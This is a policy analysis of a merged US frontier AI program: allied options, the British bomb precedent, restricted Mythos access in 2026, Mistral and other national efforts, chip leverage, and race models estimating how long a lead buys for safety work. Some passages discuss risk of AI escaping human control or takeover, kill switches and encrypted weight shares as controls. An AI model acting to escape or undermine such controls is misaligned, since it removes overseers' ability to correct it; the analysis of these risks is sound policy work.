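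| Response | Conditions that favor it | What stays outside the program |
|---|---|---|
| Join | Washington needs something the ally has and offers real influence in return | Local developers that the ally can't or won't stop |
| Buy access | The ally trusts the supply, or lacks the chips and power to train its own models | Local developers, with fewer customers |
| Build a rival | Washington refuses or interrupts access, and the ally can still get chips | A developer with state backing |
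| Resist | The ally controls a scarce input and can bear American retaliation | Local developers and users of Chinese models |

### The British bomb

Britain once joined an American weapons program and then lost access to its information. In August 1943 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to combine the British atomic project with the American one, and about two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos. The next year the two leaders privately agreed to continue full cooperation after the war. But the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 ended the sharing of weapon information with all foreign countries. Most members of Congress didn't know about the wartime agreements when they voted for it.

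In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the design, and Britain tested it off the coast of Western Australia in October 1952.

Britain could also bargain with its claim to half the uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it gave up its wartime veto over American use of the bomb and let the United States take all the Congo's ore for two years. In return, Washington promised to share information in nine areas, none of which covered weapon design.

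Full cooperation resumed only after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik and Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, both in late 1957. Congress then let the government share weapon designs with allies that had already made "substantial progress" on their own. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement in July 1958.

The McMahon Act delayed the British bomb but did not prevent it, and Britain had to build a rival program before it could join the American one. Britain's uranium ore won it much smaller concessions than its hydrogen bomb did. This is only one case, though, and France did not get comparable terms after it tested a bomb in 1960.

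An ally excluded from the program would start with some advantages that Britain lacked, since it could download open weights and might already have companies that train large models. But no ally can make a substitute for Nvidia's chips, whereas Britain could make its own plutonium. Britain's first bomb was also useful as a deterrent even though American bombs were better, while a model a year behind the program's might be of little use against cyberattacks planned with a newer model. An ally that took six years to catch up, as Britain did, would probably miss the period when the program's lead mattered most.

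### Restricted access in 2026

Allies have already lost some access to American models. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered unusually dangerous in cyberattacks, to 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organizations. Britain's AISI tested the model. But of the eight European national cybersecurity agencies that Politico contacted, only Germany's confirmed that it was in talks with Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

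Countries then sought access separately. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reported that Anthropic had turned down EU regulators. Three Japanese banks reportedly got Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. OpenAI offered the EU its latest model.

The export-control directive of 12 June made the problem worse, because it shut out customers who already had access. European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier responded that emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners" (Techzine, *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*). The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was among those affected, while some early testers, including the American companies Dragos and Cisco, kept a preview version (Constantin, 2026, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*). Washington also restored access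 for certain American organizations first (Euronews, 2026, *Anthropic cleared to restore Mythos 5 access to certain US organisations*).

Anthropic got the directive lifted after 18 days by agreeing to coordinate with the US government on release procedures for all its current and future models, according to IO+'s *US lifts ban on Anthropic AI models in Europe* (2026). European customers therefore got the models back on terms that Washington can influence again. ENISA obtained Mythos 5 only in September, three months after selected partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026)).

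The allied response was mild. In late June, with the directive still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of chips and critical minerals. *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), an Axios report carried by Ya Libnan, quotes Regnier as saying that EU legislation was not up for negotiation. It also quotes Omran Sharaf, an Emirati official who wanted trusted partners to help set the controls instead of having them imposed. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that governments kept the dispute to informal talks at the July NATO summit in Ankara.

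A permanent merger might provoke a stronger reaction than an 18-day interruption. On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. According to *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty* (Sevenard and Cook, 2026), the Commission acknowledged in the plan that developers outside the EU build most frontier capabilities and that the process for deciding who gets them is often opaque.

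### Buying access or building a rival

European researchers agreed that the June directive was a warning but disagreed about what to do. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe can develop models like Mythos. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, he recommends securing access through contracts tied to data-center investment and backed by credible trade threats. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models because the United States can switch off American ones at any time.

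Röttger's approach would cost less, but a contract with a company gives little protection if the company's government orders it to stop supplying the ally. After a merger, the supplier and the government would be the same party, so the ally would need a treaty. A copy of the weights in the ally's own data center would be safer still. Britain has a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons. It obtains Trident missiles from the United States but puts its own warheads on them and controls their use. Washington would be more reluctant to hand over weights, since a thief could copy them and the ally could train them further. The ally would also need each new version, so Washington could still pressure it by withholding updates.

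Public plans for building a rival have concentrated on hardware. In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion fund for four or five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. She compared the idea to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments jointly fund. One gigafactory with Blackwell chips could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days. In October 2025, the Commission added a Frontier AI Initiative to bring leading European developers together.

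But neither plan amounts to a public frontier laboratory, which would need a permanent research staff and someone with the authority to give most of the chips to one model. Spreading the money over several countries makes the plan easier to agree on but would make a single large training run harder. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich, also quoted in The Decoder, called for an "Airbus moment" in AI, after the European aircraft maker that broke Boeing's dominance. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen pointed out that Europe lacks large data centers and enough electricity for them, and that German power generation has fallen to its 1985 level.

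### Mistral

Europe already has a potential national champion in Mistral, a private company that three former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded in Paris in 2023. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Mistral secures €3B Series D to push sovereign AI* (2026). The €3 billion was less than a third of what xAI raised in 2024. Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* reports that Anthropic's valuation is about 40 times as high as Mistral's.

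No government owns Mistral, but France could block a foreign takeover because its investment-screening rules cover AI. Samsung led Mistral's September round with the American firm PSG Equity and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund. Other participants included France's public investment bank Bpifrance, the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, and American investors such as Andreessen Horowitz and BlackRock. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines that print advanced chips, had become the largest shareholder a year earlier with a stake of around 11% (Reuters' *Europe’s most valuable AI startup secures €1.7bn with ASML as lead investor* (2025)).

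The French state is also a Mistral customer. Mistral signed an agreement with the armed forces ministry in January 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. It would be awkward for France to surrender a company with military contracts to an American program, and France has a history of insisting on independent weapons.

Mistral opened a preview of its largest model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on the 29th. The model has about a trillion weights, of which roughly 50 billion are active at a time. Mistral told the press that it trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips (Gerke, *Mistral stellt sein bislang größtes KI-Modell vor*). At the speed this report assumes for Blackwell chips, 100 days on that cluster would supply about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold and a third of the American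 states' threshold.

Large 4's early results were respectable but below the frontier. It trailed GPT-6 Astra and two Chinese open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on a software development test. On a benchmark of legal work, it scored three times as high as Astra, according to Journal du Net. Mistral also says the model leads Western open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis index but is behind the best Chinese ones, according to News.at's *Mistral Large 4*. These are Mistral's own figures, from tests it chose. Since the best Chinese open models trail the closed frontier by roughly four to seven months, Large 4 is probably at least half a year behind in general ability.

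In July, Mistral was completing 50 megawatts (MW) of data centers near Paris, and it expects to have 200 MW in 2027 and a gigawatt by 2030, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral AI louera ses GPU Nvidia à Microsoft*. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, 50 MW could support 25,000 Blackwell chips. If Mistral filled the sites with them and stopped serving customers, it could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 46 days. An embargo on new chips would therefore come too late to keep Mistral below that threshold, although the company would soon fall behind the program without new chips.

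Mistral's expansion also depends on the United States. The chips come from Nvidia, and Microsoft has agreed to finance much of the construction and rent some of the capacity. Microsoft took no new shares in return (Stanciuc, *Microsoft to fund Mistral’s European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, 2026). To reduce the risk for future sites, Mistral is asking European companies to commit in advance to several years of computing (Mistral AI, *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*, 2026).

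The same announcement added Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to Mistral's platform, so European customers can already run a Chinese model in a European data center under a European contract. If Washington cut off access to its models, they could switch to GLM-5.2 without sending any data to China.

### Smaller efforts

The table compares efforts in other allied and partner countries. Most of the amounts come from announcements in 2024 and 2025, so current budgets may be larger. The last column uses the same chip speeds as earlier and assumes that a whole site or allocation is devoted to one model.

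| Country | Main effort | Money | Compute | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Cohere | C$240 million from the government | Rented, including a new site in Ontario | Unknown |
| Britain | Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | 5,448 GH200s (Isambard-AI) | 531 days |
| Japan | New company with SoftBank and others | About ¥1 trillion over five years (reported) | 6,128 H200s (the public ABCI 3.0) | 472 days |
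| South Korea | Competition for national models | About ₩530 billion | 50,000 Nvidia chips planned for the state | 23 days |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, with G42 and OpenAI | Several billion dollars | About 100,000 Blackwells planned in the first stage | 12 days |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain | Sovereign wealth fund | Up to 35,000 GB300s approved in 2025 | 33 days |

Cohere would be a useful supplier to a government that lost access to American models, but it isn't close to the frontier. Aidan Gomez, who co-wrote the 2017 transformer paper, co-founded the company in Toronto in 2019. It sells businesses and governments customized models designed to run on few chips, and investors valued it at about $7 billion in September 2025. Canada is paying for computing at a data center run by the American company CoreWeave. Cohere executive A.J. Bhadelia told Axios that governments' attitude is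 to work with the American system where possible, and that for the rest, "We'll build around what we can't."

Britain would have strong reasons to try to join the US program. It has DeepMind's London researchers and better access to American models than most countries, and starting a rival would put both at risk. Its £500 million is for backing many young companies and would not pay for a large frontier developer.

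South Korea's effort is the most systematic. The government chose five teams in August 2025 and planned to eliminate the weaker ones in stages. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, one of the country's largest internet companies, partly because a component of its model used weights from Alibaba's Qwen. Korea was apparently willing to lose a strong contestant to avoid relying on Chinese weights. Nvidia has promised Korea more than 260,000 chips by 2030, most of them for private companies, so the government would have good hardware as long as Washington allowed the deliveries.

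The Gulf states have money and electricity but fewer researchers. They have invested in several of the companies that a merger would absorb. For example, the Abu Dhabi firm MGX owns shares in OpenAI and xAI. If the program bought out such investors, they would have cash and a reason to invest it in a company outside the program. Such a partnership could build on the collaboration that Mistral AI announced with the Saudi company Humain on 24 August.

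### Leverage over chips

Allies control several steps in making the chips the program would need. ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Its machines use mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Japanese companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used in lithography. SK Hynix and Samsung supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside each AI processor, and the main alternative is the American company Micron.

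These inputs differ in how quickly a cutoff would hurt. If the Netherlands blocked new lithography machines, factories could keep using the ones they had, and the loss would affect the program only when planned factories opened late. Refusing to service installed machines would reduce output sooner. A Korean halt in memory exports would take effect faster still, because each new AI processor needs new memory and manufacturers keep limited stocks. None of these measures would affect the chips already in the program's data centers.

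The Netherlands would also find it hard to aim an embargo at the United States. Most of ASML's advanced machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, whose factories supply everyone, including Mistral. Washington could retaliate against ASML, since it makes its light sources in San Diego. Washington could also cut off Nvidia chips or access to American cloud services. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market, and losing their services would disrupt European businesses within hours.

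On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in Nijmegen. Within days China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and carmakers around the world ran short of simple chips that cost a few cents each. The Netherlands suspended the order after seven weeks. China could stop deliveries immediately because it controlled the final stage of production. A Dutch lithography embargo would work much more slowly, so Washington would have more time to make the Netherlands back down.

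Allies could therefore use this kind of leverage more effectively to negotiate membership than to stop a program. An ally could more credibly promise reliable supplies if it joined than threaten a total embargo if it didn't. The Congolese uranium also got Britain only limited help, though the program would need allied chip equipment for longer than America needed that ore.

### Proposals to admit allies

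The philosopher William MacAskill worked out the terms of such a bargain in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He models the project on Intelsat, an international organization founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, in which the United States at first held a majority share. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Other countries, including China, could join later by buying shares.

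The United States would hold 52% of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15% between them. Washington could therefore win any ordinary vote alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other founders together would have 67%, barely enough. Companies could buy shares but not vote, which would make two-thirds easier to reach.

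Half the project's computing would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country could use a kill switch on the data centers, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights. These provisions would let allies stop the project if Washington broke the agreement. They are the provisions Washington would be least likely to accept. Forethought concedes this by suggesting a weaker version in which each founder could destroy only its own chips.

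MacAskill thinks the United States might agree to share costs, recruit foreign researchers and secure its chip supply. Allies could threaten to withhold equipment, keep their citizens from working on American projects or start an "Airbus for AGI". He argues that these threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up little by accepting an offer that leaves it in control. That seems right for the voting shares but less so for the kill switches. MacAskill has since become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because he now gives more weight to a slower software-driven takeoff.

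Middle powers could instead work together without the United States. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for cooperation among democracies so that they would not have to choose between "hegemons and hyperscalers". The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) that countries outside the two AI superpowers pool money, researchers and computing power.

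Such a coalition could train a large model. The world outside the United States and China has roughly 1.6 million H100 equivalents, by the rough estimate used earlier. If the coalition reserved 5% of them, it could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 36 days, or one of 10^27 FLOP in almost a year. Renting the chips for a full year would cost about $1.4 billion. However, American companies own many of those chips, and the members would have to agree on who led the project and where to train the model. A coalition would probably be more effective as a customer that negotiated access for all its members, because Washington could no longer favor one member's banks or agencies over another's.

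### What admission would change

Admitting allies would bring some outsiders under the program's rules, but not every AI company in a member country. Under MacAskill's proposal, members would need approval only for training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Without approval, Mistral could train a model with thirty times the compute its Large 4 cluster could supply in 100 days, and it could keep publishing weights. If better methods cut compute needs sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^27 FLOP at the start would take 10^26 about 15 months later. The project could lower the limit, but each reduction would affect more of its members' companies.

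Mistral wouldn't be covered until France joined, and France isn't one of the founders. Even a member government would need its own licensing law, a way to detect secret training runs and courts willing to enforce its decisions. In the EU, some of that might require agreement from EU institutions as well as national governments. A government that had put public money into a local developer would also have a reason to interpret the limit leniently.

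Adding members would also give more people access to the program's secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union, reached Los Alamos through the British mission. Encrypting the model weights in parts would not protect training methods.

Membership would do more to limit where an outsider could train models. A researcher who left the program couldn't move to London or Amsterdam to train them if Britain and the Netherlands enforced the same limit on data centers. The founders also include most of the countries that supply chip equipment, and under MacAskill's plan they could reserve the most advanced chips for the project. That would slow down outsiders even in countries that never joined.

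It would also make the remaining countries more attractive to developers who wanted independence. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would be the obvious choices, because they are building large data centers and would have no founders' votes. The program could offer them shares or refuse them new chips. But if it refused them chips after the first large sites had opened, their governments could still use the chips they already had, or rent them to a developer that no member would host.

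## How large a lead would the program need?

Even if the program admitted allies, some capable developers would probably remain outside it. The program can still serve its purpose if they are far enough behind. With a six-month lead, it can stop for six months before the nearest outsider catches up, or work at half speed for a year. Either way, it gets six months of safety work that would have put it behind in an even race. After that, it has to speed up again or let the outsider pass.

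The relevant lead is the time the nearest outsider would need to reach the program's present position. Published estimates put open-weight models roughly four to seven months behind, but they measure past lags, so they are only a rough guide. The outsider's speed may also depend on the program. AI Futures' *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to distill and less advanced methods to steal. A summary of the same group's plan for a leading company, *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, suggests that an early slowdown would reduce the lead very little if China's progress came mostly from leaked American models and algorithms. Nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from these leaks.

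### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much safety a team would give up to stay ahead. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

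Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Capabilities range from 0 to μ, so a larger μ gives skill more weight relative to risk-taking. Dropping every precaution raises a team's score by at most one point, which matters a great deal if μ is 1 and much less if μ is 4.

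Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than losing. But it also adds a risk of ε in the one case in n where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at

s = μ / (en),

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. Safety falls as n rises because a team with a small chance of winning has little to lose by being reckless.

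If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader can set its safety by the size of its lead. Let Δ be the difference in capability between the top two teams. The leader chooses

s = Δ / e,

up to a maximum of 1, because at that level the second team no longer gains by cutting its own precautions to compete. A leader whose margin is at least e can therefore be completely safe. If the teams halve their enmity, the leader needs only half the margin.

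In the intermediate case, a team knows its own capability but not the others'. The table gives the probability of disaster in all three cases, using the model's formulas with e = 1.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 | Two teams, μ = 4 | Five teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

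Danger falls as skill matters more and usually rises with the number of teams. But when teams know only their own capability and e is 0.5, five teams are safer than two once μ exceeds about 3.8. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

A program needs to know roughly where its rivals are to tell how long it can pause, although the race is more dangerous when teams know about their rivals than when they know nothing. Secrecy might reduce that danger, but Armstrong and colleagues point out that it also interferes with the trust teams need to reach agreements.

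A merger that reduced five teams to two would lower the risk from 67% to 42% in the bottom row at μ = 2. That probably understates the benefit, because the merged team gains no extra capability in the model, whereas pooling would presumably increase Δ. On the other hand, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster in this model, so an outsider that finishes second with a dangerous system does no harm. Teams also make a single choice and can't pause, catch up or learn how to make AI safer, and the model doesn't convert Δ into months. Armstrong and colleagues mention other refinements they left out, such as varying levels of enmity between teams.

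*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that being behind led participants in a laboratory race to make unsafe choices. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Each game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. If developers behave the same way, a long lead would make the program more cautious and its rivals more reckless. However, unsafe choices in the game put only the participant who made them at risk, whereas an AI accident could harm everyone.

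### What extra months might buy

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models the race over a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, safety knowledge builds up month by month and reduces the danger at every later level of capability, so a slower laboratory reaches the most dangerous levels better prepared. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain, but a laboratory that slows down alone risks losing the commercial prize to a rival.

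| Situation | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three equal laboratories racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Two equal laboratories racing | 28 months | 53% |
| One rule for all, with at most 12 months of delay | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule for all, with no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

The third row is the closest to a merged program that uses all of a one-year lead. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a risk of a little over 60% for a six-month delay. In the model, leads of this size would therefore remove less than half of the risk. Cutting it to 12% would take about three extra years, far longer than the best closed models' current lead of a few months.

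A lead also does not reduce the danger from other developers' systems. When one of Gan's three laboratories slows to the pace that would be best for all three together, the other two slow only a little, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. If all three slowed to that pace, the probability would be 6%.

These percentages are based on guesses. The 75% comes from an example that AI Futures offered only as an illustration. The same example supposed that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. Gan then tuned the model so that a 12-month pause would lower the risk to that 40%, so the model can't be independent evidence that a year of delay helps that much. The model also treats the laboratories as equals, and Gan acknowledges that visible leads could change the results.

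### Whether merging would widen the lead

Forethought describes an apparent paradox in which speeding up American development could reduce racing with China, because a country with a longer lead can slow down later and still stay ahead. Pooling the companies' compute would be one way to get that lead.

But a single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and with fewer teams trying different ideas it might innovate less. China might merge its own developers in response, perhaps faster than the United States could. It might also try to slow the American program, for example by blockading Taiwan and its chip factories. Even if the lead grew, a program that politicians had presented to the public as a way to beat China would be hard to stop at the crucial moment. That objection is weaker for a merger whose declared purpose is to end a race.

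Forethought's best guess is that racing between the United States and China would get worse. It says this might be wrong if China lacks the compute to compete or if the American merger goes surprisingly smoothly. The first condition has some support, since most frontier computing is in the United States. The second is harder to believe because a merger would start disputes over compensation, staff and security clearances.

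*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes a merger that goes smoothly. In the ending where the leading company, the fictional OpenBrain, slows down, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the advanced AI projects of five trailing companies. They have to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%. OpenBrain can then rebuild its models more safely without China overtaking it. The story illustrates how consolidation is supposed to work, but its authors chose how well the merger went.

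### Counting the months

A simple ledger can show what a merger would have to achieve. Assume that the program starts four months ahead of the best outsider. It pools the compute of three equal laboratories, and frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. Without a merger, one laboratory would need

ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years,

or about eight months, to triple its compute. Assume finally that the disruption of merging costs six months of progress. The program is left with 4 + 8 − 6 = 6 months. The table changes one assumption at a time.

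| Change | Starting lead | Pooling | Disruption | Resulting lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +8 | −6 | 6 months |
| Best outsider is seven months behind | 7 | +8 | −6 | 9 months |
| An equally advanced developer stays outside | 0 | +8 | −6 | 2 months |
| Pooling only doubles the leader's compute | 4 | +5 | −6 | 3 months |
| Five equal laboratories merge | 4 | +12 | −6 | 10 months |
| Training methods also improve threefold a year | 4 | +5 | −6 | 3 months |
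| Merging costs three months | 4 | +8 | −3 | 9 months |
| Merging costs a year | 4 | +8 | −12 | None |

Eight months is probably too high an estimate of the lead from pooling, because it ignores better training methods, which would also help a separate laboratory reach the program's level. If methods improve threefold a year while compute grows fivefold, the laboratory's effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and it reaches that level in ln 3 / ln 15 years, or about five months. If methods improve sixfold a year, pooling gives a lead of only four months. OpenBrain's increase from 20% to 50% would give a lead of about seven months if methods did not improve and about three if they improved sixfold a year.

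The benefit would also take time. In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months, but quadrupling a developer's research compute only doubles its pace of progress. Under those assumptions, tripling the compute would eventually add nine and a half months to the program's lead, but only about three and a half after six months and five and a half after a year. The disruption would start on the first day, and if the program made no progress for six months before it could use the pooled chips, an outsider four months behind would overtake it.

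The time lost to disruption is the hardest part to estimate. Google combined its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April 2023 and released its first Gemini model that December. Those laboratories already had the same owner, and their staff didn't need security clearances. A merger of competing companies under government control could easily delay work by more than six months, especially if many researchers refused to join.

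The row with an equally advanced developer outside the program could describe Alphabet, if the program took its AI team but let it keep a copy of the weights. It could also describe a company that Congress left off the list by mistake. In either case the program would start with no lead, and any lead it gained would depend entirely on the merger going well.

A Chinese merger would reduce the lead in the same way. If two equal Chinese developers pooled their compute, and that compute was also growing fivefold a year, they would gain about five months, leaving the program one month ahead. The disruption of merging would slow them too, though China's government might force a merger through faster.

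### Stolen weights

A thief who copied the program's newest weights would immediately have a model as good as the program's best, however long the lead had been. The program would still have more compute and know more about how it built the model, so it could probably train the next one sooner. But if the program had paused, it would have no newer model in training, and the thief could start improving the stolen one right away.

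Forethought thinks that merging would make weights harder to steal, because there would be fewer systems to protect and the program would have the government's best security. But merging might also provoke stronger and earlier attacks, before the program's defenses were ready. Forethought therefore expects merging to protect weights better against weaker thieves than against China.

Averaging the risk of theft into the estimated lead would be misleading. If the chance of theft were one in three, a six-month lead would have an expected value of four months, but the program would actually have either six months or almost none. It might not know which, because a thief would have good reason to hide the theft.

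### Research done by AI

AI systems that speed up AI research could affect the program's lead more than any other factor. Suppose the program's models triple its pace of research for three months while the best outsider continues at the ordinary pace. The program makes nine months of ordinary progress and the outsider makes three, so a six-month lead becomes a twelve-month one. If the program then pauses and the outsider gets models that triple its own pace, the outsider can catch up in four months. Automated research can therefore lengthen a lead measured in ordinary progress while shortening the pause that the lead allows.

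The companies' figures show rapid automation but do not measure how much faster research has become. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. Humans still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully still needed human help.

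The ledger requires a comparison between a company and its rivals, which neither figure provides. Outsiders can now buy access to many of the same models the leaders use, so the leaders' advantage is mostly the difference between the models they use internally and the ones they sell. If the program stopped selling access, that advantage would grow, and outsiders would have to use open-weight models or build their own research tools.

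Safety rules could reduce the program's lead further. Under one AI Futures proposal, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. The delay would give people time to study a model before companies used it to build its successor. But the best open models are less than nine months behind the frontier, so an outsider that ignored the rule could have better research tools than a program that obeyed it.

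### How long safety work might take

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, published a set of plans that differ mainly in how much time they allow. Plan A relies on an international agreement that could slow development for perhaps ten years. In Plan B the US government makes the American lead a priority, and developers can spend one to three years reducing the risk that AI escapes human control. In Plan C a leading company has a lead of two to nine months and is willing to use much of it for the same purpose. Greenblatt guessed that the chance of an AI takeover was about 13% under Plan B, 20% under Plan C, and 75% with almost no safety effort.

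A merged program resembles Plan B politically, but the six-month lead in the ledger would give it only as much time as Plan C. Marsh's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* uses the same scheme and puts the lead for Plan B at a year or more. The lead in the ledger would reach twelve months if the merger caused no disruption, or if five equal laboratories merged, the best outsider started seven months behind, and methods did not improve in the meantime.

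To pause safely, the program would need a lead longer than the pause itself. The AI 2040 roadmap is a version of Plan C for a leader one to twelve months ahead. That leader would pause once its AI systems were capable enough to take over most safety research, and use most of the lead to make them trustworthy. It would need the remaining time so that those systems could still work carefully while competitors caught up. *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome, even with a responsible leader.

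When the program pauses also matters. AI Futures prefers to slow down late, when the danger is greatest and more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan assumes that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the capability scale, which takes only the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. A program that used up its lead early would therefore get less from it. But waiting is also risky, because a theft or a breakthrough elsewhere could erase the lead before the program uses it.

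All these estimates are weak. The ranges in the plans mostly describe how much time a developer might have, which is easier to guess than how much it would need. Nobody has yet made such a system safe, so there is no record of how long it takes. The estimates also come from a small group of researchers who use the same scheme and borrow one another's numbers. Two months might be enough if alignment turns out to be easy, but even three years might be too short if it requires a new scientific theory.

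In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over competitors. A company that stops while an equally advanced rival continues may only change who builds the dangerous system, and the same reasoning applies to a merged program. But the condition also gives a developer that wants to continue a reason to underestimate its lead. A merged program with a similar rule would need someone outside its management to estimate the lead.

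### The dangers of a very long lead

The program might want more than the minimum lead. Anthropic argues that the political system in which developers first build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports extending the American lead over China, partly to gain time to manage risks and partly to strengthen the United States in negotiations.

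Marsh is less sure that a longer lead would help those negotiations. China would have more reason to accept a deal if it expected to lose the race, but the United States would have less reason to offer one. Marsh therefore has doubts about a law that would let the government consolidate compute to extend the American lead, even though such a law would improve the American position if talks failed. The law could also make China feel less secure and lead it to escalate.

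A long enough lead could threaten every other country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what might happen if AI research sped up so much that the first project to build AGI soon had systems far beyond anyone else's. That project might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other militaries and stop anyone else from building a comparable system. Forethought calls this speculative, but other countries might respond before anyone knew whether the threat was real, by stealing the project's model weights, skipping safety work to catch up, or attacking its data centers.

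Six months of heavily automated research might have that effect, though six months of progress at today's pace would hardly do so. Forethought proposes offering countries outside the project a large share of the benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. Those promises would be harder to believe if the program kept its lead secret.
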